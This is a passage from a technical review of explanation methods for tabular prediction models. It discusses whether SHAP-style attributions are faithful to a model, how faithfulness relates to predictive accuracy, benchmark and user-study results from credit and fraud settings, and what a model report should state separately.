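Balfaqih and Arief conclude the opposite, that the disagreement reflects real differences between models. When they replaced a model's top five columns with values from random training rows, the predicted probability changed by 19.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 points for random columns. This shows that the lists contain columns that matter to their own models. To show that the differences between lists come from the models, they would also have to replace each list's columns in the other models' inputs and find a smaller change.

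### Different explanations can both be faithful

A faithful explanation describes one model, so two models that make the same prediction can have different faithful explanations. Suppose lender A's model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and lender B's refuses anyone with three or more late payments. Both refuse an applicant with debts at 50% of income and three late payments. The correct explanation is debt for A and late payments for B. Paying off enough debt would change A's decision but not B's.

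In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating explanations by a principle they call model relativism, which says that an explanation should change when the model works differently. Measures that compare every model's explanation with one fixed correct answer break this principle. The paper also proposes that explanations should not depend on how a model behaves on rows unlike the data. The two principles conflict for the tree and the linear model with a duplicated column, because these models work differently but give identical outputs on every row that occurs.

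Whether models that make the same predictions get the same explanations depends on the value function. Two models that agree on every row that can occur have identical conditional Shapley values, even if they belong to different model families. Their marginal Shapley values can still differ, and can show which copy of a duplicated feature a model uses.

A faithful list of reasons explains why this model refused an applicant. It is a weaker guide to what the applicant should change before applying again, because the lender may have retrained the model by then. Brunet and colleagues point out that such explanations may have little value to applicants, or even harm them, without some guarantee about how long the model will stay in use.

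A lender could check how many models of nearly equal accuracy give the same reasons. Thackshanaramana's reliability score is the average rank correlation between the models' attributions for one row, taken over all pairs of models. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When their score was below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time. The cut-offs come from the same datasets as these results. Four of the five models are tree ensembles, so a high score may mainly reflect agreement among trees.

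*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) warns that averaging the explanations of several models can hide distinct ways of reaching the same prediction. If half the models rely only on one column and half only on another, the average gives each column 50%, which describes none of the models. The averaged explanation is faithful if a lender also bases its decisions on the average of the models' outputs, because the Shapley values of an averaged output are the averages of the separate models' Shapley values.

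## Should explanation quality be judged apart from predictive accuracy?

The two lenders described earlier refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and each has a faithful explanation. Neither explanation indicates which lender is better at predicting who will default. The data, the model and the explanation form three pairs, and a study can check each pair separately:

| Relation | Question | Typical check |
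|---|---|---|
| Model to data (accuracy) | Do the predictions match the outcomes? | AUC, $R^2$ |
| Explanation to model (faithfulness) | Do the scores reflect what the model computes? | Faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness |
| Explanation to data (data alignment) | Do the scores describe how the columns relate to the outcome? | Comparison with a known formula or with expert knowledge |

### An exact explanation of a poor model

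The argument for judging faithfulness apart from accuracy has four premises:

1. A Shapley value depends on the model, the row and the background data. The actual outcome $y$ does not appear in the formula.
2. A faithfulness test compares the scores with changes in the model's output, so it makes no use of $y$ either.
3. An accuracy test compares the model's output with $y$ and makes no use of the scores.
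4. Accuracy and faithfulness can therefore fail independently, and they have different remedies. A better explainer does not improve the predictions, and a better model does not repair the explainer.

If this is right, a single figure for both would hide which of them had failed. A poor linear model is a good test case. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the outcome is $y=0.5x_1+x_1x_2$. The best linear model is $0.5x_1$, because a linear model cannot represent the interaction, and its $R^2$ is only 0.2. For the row $(1,1)$, its marginal Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. A model that has learned the formula exactly has Shapley values of 1 and 0.5 for the same row. An explainer could report either the right or the wrong scores for each model:

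| Model | $R^2$ | Reported scores | Faithful to the model | Match the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.2 | 0.5, 0 | yes | no |
| Linear | 0.2 | 1, 0.5 | no | yes |
| Exact | 1 | 1, 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Exact | 1 | 0.5, 1 | no | no |

The exact explanation of the linear model is useful even though the model predicts poorly. The zero attribution for $x_2$ shows a developer that the model ignores a column that matters. A lender that used this model would also have to give a declined applicant the reasons for the actual decision.

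The second row of the table is the dangerous one, because the scores look right to an expert but misdescribe the model. To test how people respond to such explanations, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors image classifications with explanations that were either faithful or unfaithful, and either consistent or inconsistent with expert knowledge. They told everyone that all the models were 97% accurate. When doctors judged chest X-rays, their trust in a model depended on whether the explanation agreed with medical knowledge. The students, who could not judge this, relied more on the stated faithfulness. The study was small and used invented explanations of images, but it suggests that expert approval is a poor test of faithfulness.

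### Faithfulness tests that depend on accuracy

The second premise fails for tests that use outcomes. For example, the first version of Uddin's fraud study measured comprehensiveness as the drop in AUC after removing the top columns. A model with an AUC of 0.5 already ranks cases no better than chance, so an exact explanation and a random one would both score about zero on that test.

Confidence can also link explanation quality to predictive accuracy. Accurate models are often confident, so saturated probabilities may lower their faithfulness scores even if the explainer is exact. These links are reasons to leave outcomes out of faithfulness tests and to use logits where possible, but they do not show that accurate models have better explanations.

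### A benchmark on 32 tables

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, from May 2026, looked for a link between accuracy and explanation quality. It tuned logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on 32 classification tables with 4 to 1,776 features, and explained the models' predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation. Feature Ablation replaces one column at a time with its mean and uses the change in output as the column's score.

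For each dataset, the benchmark explained up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. It grouped the results by the model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases flagged). The table below gives averages for the correctly classified rows. The paper reverses the sign of faithfulness so that lower is better, but the table restores the original sign, so 1 is best.

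| F1 (%) | Faithfulness, LIME | Faithfulness, KernelSHAP | Faithfulness, Feature Ablation | Entropy, KernelSHAP | Entropy, Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.70 | 1.85 |
| 55–60 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 2.78 | 2.01 |
| 60–65 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 2.90 | 1.69 |
| 65–70 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 3.20 | 1.77 |
| 70–75 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 3.61 | 2.04 |
| 75–80 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 4.69 | 3.10 |
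| 80–85 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 1.48 |
| 85–90 | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 3.78 | 2.26 |
| 90–95 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 3.82 | 2.07 |
| 95–100 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 4.49 | 2.28 |

Faithfulness did not rise steadily with F1 under any explainer, and under KernelSHAP it fell by half. Explanations of wrong predictions were also about as faithful as those of correct ones. KernelSHAP's faithfulness, averaged over the ten groups, was 0.42 for correctly classified rows and 0.40 for the others. Both results fit the argument for judging explanations separately, but the comparison between F1 groups is weak evidence because the groups contain different tables. An F1 of 95% mostly reflects an easier table, and the benchmark did not compare better and worse models of the same table.

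Entropy under KernelSHAP and LIME tended to rise with F1, so more accurate models appeared to have denser explanations. However, entropy also correlated with the number of features (0.71), which the paper suggests may be the real cause. The benchmark did not normalise entropy for the number of features.

KernelSHAP may have added to the effect because it used 200 samples regardless of the number of columns. Its highest entropy in the 75–80% group was 7.19, which is possible only with more than 1,300 columns, and 200 samples cannot determine that many coefficients. Feature Ablation does not sample, and its entropy in the top F1 group was about half of KernelSHAP's.

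The Faithfulness Estimate perturbs columns and checks whether the attribution scores match the changes in output. Feature Ablation gets near-perfect faithfulness because it computes its scores from the same kind of change. If both used the same replacement values, the match would be perfect by construction. Feature Ablation can still explain a model poorly. For the earlier "any" model, it gives every column of a row of ones a score of zero, because removing one column never changes the output.

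Selectivity, which removes columns cumulatively in order of importance, separated the explainers much less. Its averages were similar for all three in most groups.

The benchmark cannot rank model families either. It pooled the three models within each F1 group, and it included no neural networks.

### Learning about the world from an explanation

The four-row table also shows the main objection to judging explanations separately from accuracy. When the model equals the true formula, a faithful explanation always matches that formula, so someone who wants to learn about the world has good reason to care about accuracy.

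Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how much predictive accuracy helps when explanations of a model are used as evidence about the data. They first reviewed 181 papers, most of them in business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42.5% used explanations this way, though only 16.1% did so in leading journals. To test this practice, they simulated 81 tables of 5,000 rows from known formulas, varying the number of columns, the correlation between them, and the number of nonlinear and interaction terms.

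They measured two kinds of data alignment. For direction alignment, they changed one column of a row and checked whether its score moved the same way as the true outcome. For strength alignment, they applied the same explainer to the model and to the true formula and computed the rank correlation between the two lists of importances. The best model for each table had high alignment on average, but for some tables it was as low as about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing.

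They then varied accuracy within each table by changing the model settings and the number of training rows, building three models in each of four accuracy ranges from 70–75% to 85–90%. Each step of five percentage points raised SHAP's direction alignment by 0.104 on average, or about 0.3 from the lowest range to the highest. This is much better evidence about the effect of accuracy than a comparison between different tables, but it concerns data alignment, not faithfulness. A more accurate model is closer to the true formula, so its explanation can match the formula better even if the explainer is no more faithful to the model.

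Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reading explanations as facts about the data. They have strong evidence that it is not sufficient. They took the ten best models for each table, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and compared how the models ranked the columns. In one table, one model ranked a column first and another ranked it 11th of 20. Correlated columns reduced alignment the most.

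A model with low accuracy can still have a correct explanation, because noise limits the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose the outcome is positive 70% of the time when $x_1=1$ and 30% of the time when $x_1=0$. The best possible model is right only 70% of the time, yet its exact explanation correctly identifies $x_1$. A model's accuracy should therefore be compared with the best achievable accuracy, which is rarely known for real data.

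For SHAP, agreement between the importance rankings of equally accurate models had a correlation of 0.79 with strength alignment, so low agreement was a useful warning sign. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with strength alignment. Explanation agreement was much less informative about direction, with a correlation of 0.33. Averaging the explanations of several models improved alignment a little but did not remove the worst cases. Wang and colleagues recommend using explainers to propose hypotheses and testing them with other methods, such as experiments or causal analysis.

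### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness can justify claims about how a phenomenon works. An accuracy check compares the model's outputs with outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither takes the phenomenon's causes or mechanism as an input, so combining the two cannot establish what the mechanism is. Oh and Jin support this with three cases:

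- Neural networks trained to detect a respiratory infection relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the label. The explanations reported this reliance faithfully, and the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.
- A misleading feature may predict the outcome in every population that anyone can test. More data will not reveal the problem, because a model that uses this feature makes the same predictions as one that uses the real cause.
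- A model may agree with the phenomenon on every possible input but reach its outputs through different internal steps.

The duplicated column from earlier is a tabular version of the misleading feature. Suppose only $x_1$ causes the outcome and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. A tree that splits on $x_2$ predicts as accurately as one that splits on $x_1$, and its marginal explanation correctly gives all the credit to $x_2$. A reader might wrongly conclude that changing $x_2$ would change the outcome.

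The case of the perfect model matters less for marginal attributions. These depend only on a model's outputs, so if the phenomenon is a fixed function of the columns, any model that matches it on every input has the same marginal Shapley values as that function. The case still matters for path-dependent TreeSHAP, which depends on how the trees are laid out. In practice, the misleading feature is the serious problem for tables, because the data never contain every combination of values, and models that agree on all the observed rows can differ on the rest.

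One possible reply is to build causal assumptions into the model so that it can only represent the right structure. Oh and Jin answer that the justification then comes from those assumptions. They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis when outside theory or evidence supports it, which is close to what Wang and colleagues advise.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations can provide justified scientific understanding even though they only approximate the model. This addresses the objection that explanations are approximate, but not Oh and Jin's objection, which would remain even if every explanation were exact.

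People who use explanations may not make these distinctions. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), researchers showed explanations of a sick-leave fraud model to five fraud experts at an insurer. The experts mistook the explanations for causes. They also trusted them readily, although three techniques had picked out different columns.

### Accuracy as a substitute for testing explanations

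Many studies of explainable fraud detection do not test their explanations. Zafar and Wu (2026), in *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection*, reviewed 49 peer-reviewed articles and found that more than 80% used the model's predictive performance as a proxy for explanation quality.

Predictive accuracy cannot measure explanation quality, because a model's accuracy is the same whether its explanations come from SHAP, LIME or a list of random scores. It can also mislead in comparisons between models. In Uddin's revised fraud study, the LSTM was much less accurate than XGBoost, but its column rankings were more stable under retraining.

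Zafar and Wu also found that common ways of handling rare classes can harm explanations. Fraud is rare, so researchers often add synthetic fraud cases to the training data. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, the first version of the fraud study, Uddin and Aziz (2026) warn that if researchers add these cases before splitting the data, the cases can enter the background data used by SHAP.

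Suppose a model's average output is 0.035 on real payments and 0.5 on a background resampled to be half fraud. For a payment with an output of 0.3, the attribution scores add up to +0.265 against the real payments and −0.2 against the resampled ones. The prediction and the model's accuracy are the same in both cases, but the payment looks riskier than average against the first background and safer against the second.

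### Do sparser explanations help people?

Researchers often assume that people find short explanations easier to use. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud, and the models were logistic regression and LightGBM.

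The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in unknown columns. A neural network trained to approximate each version produced the attribution scores, so all eight were computed the same way. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four columns with the largest attribution scores, and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

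The table lists the versions from sparsest to densest. The sparsity rank is an average over datasets and models, with 1 the sparsest. The other columns are odds ratios, where values above 1 mean better accuracy or higher ratings. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average rating.

| How unknown columns are filled | Sparsity rank | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
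|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows whose output is in a chosen range | 2.15 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Zeros | 3.97 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Column means | 4.39 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Values from other rows (marginal) | 4.40 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each column drawn separately | 4.98 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Similar cases with a different decision | 5.17 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Uniform random values | 5.25 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
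| Rows like the known columns (conditional) | 5.68 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

Participants found both the two sparsest versions and the fairly dense uniform version confusing. No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident, so the explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without helping them decide better. In an analysis of individual cases, sparser attributions were associated with lower confidence, which is not necessarily a disadvantage because the extra confidence did not bring extra accuracy.

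Every participant saw exactly four columns, so the study does not show that short lists are unhelpful. Sparsity changed the relative lengths of the bars and how much of the total the four columns covered. The versions also differ in which columns they rank highest, so the clarity ratings may reflect an explanation's content more than its concentration. The study also does not compare tree ensembles with neural networks.

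*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with fraud analysts that also found no gain in performance. Analysts were 82.2% accurate with the model's score alone, 81.9% with TreeSHAP explanations and 82.7% with random ones. They took 31% longer per decision with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. Neither experiment supports treating sparsity as a benefit to users in itself.

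### What to report separately

A report on a model should give separate answers to five questions:

1. **How accurate is the model?** The report should state the result on held-out rows and how the researchers split the data.
2. **How faithful are the explanations?** It should name the explainer, the value function, the background rows and the output scale, and include a random ranking for comparison.
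3. **How sparse are they?** It should give the number of columns after encoding.
4. **Do the explanations support any claim about the world?** It should say whether other models of similar accuracy give the same explanation, and what evidence from outside the model supports the claim.
5. **Do they help the people who use them?** Only a test with users can answer this, and it should measure their decisions as well as their confidence.

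For the poor linear model, such a report would give an $R^2$ of 0.2 and state that the explanation is exact and has a nonzero score for only one of the two columns. It would also warn that the zero for $x_2$ describes the model and is not evidence that $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.
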